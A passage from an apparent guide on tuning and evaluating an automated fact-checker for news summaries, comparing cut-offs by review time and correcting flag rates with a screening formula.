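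People have to read every flag, so the cut-off should depend on how much time they have and how serious a missed error would be. This table compares three made-up cut-offs for the same 1,000 claims, allowing three minutes to review each flag.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors caught | Flags to read | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 96% | 30 | 68 | 44% | 3.4 hours |
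| Middle | 80% | 80% | 40 | 230 | 17% | 11.5 hours |
| Strict | 90% | 60% | 45 | 425 | 11% | 21.3 hours |

The best cut-off depends on how much reading time it is worth spending to catch each error, so it isn't necessarily the middle one, which has the highest balanced accuracy. The middle cut-off catches 10 more errors than the lenient one but takes 8.1 more hours of reading, or about 49 minutes per error. The strict one catches 5 more than the middle one and takes another 9.8 hours, or nearly two hours per error. That extra time may be worthwhile for crime reports, where an error can make an innocent person look guilty, but not for a list of weekend events, and a newsroom can use different cut-offs for the two.

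A team that wants to know how often its summaries are wrong, rather than which ones to fix, should correct the flag rate for the checker's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening. With $f$ as the share of claims flagged, the estimated share of changed claims is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{f + t - 1}{s + t - 1} = \frac{0.23 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.8 - 1} = 0.05.$$

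This recovers the true 5% from a flag rate of 23%, but only because the example treats the two 80% figures as exact. If the team had measured them on 100 changed and 100 sound claims, the 95% interval for the result would run from 0% to about 17%. The correction can also mislead when a team takes the two rates from a test on another writer's texts. In Fiedler's biology example, applying the same correction to both models reversed which one seemed more accurate.

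The claims that pass need some review too. In the example, 10 of the 770 passed claims are wrong. An editor who reads 100 of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding no errors, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the checker misses nothing. As a rough rule, finding no errors in 100 claims is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%, or about 23 errors among the 770.

Reviewers' verdicts on the flags and on this sample give the team fresh labelled cases without extra labelling work. The team can use them to repeat the test when new writers join, the prompt changes, or the provider updates the model. Kim and colleagues date their results for hosted models because a model can give different results a few months later under the same name.
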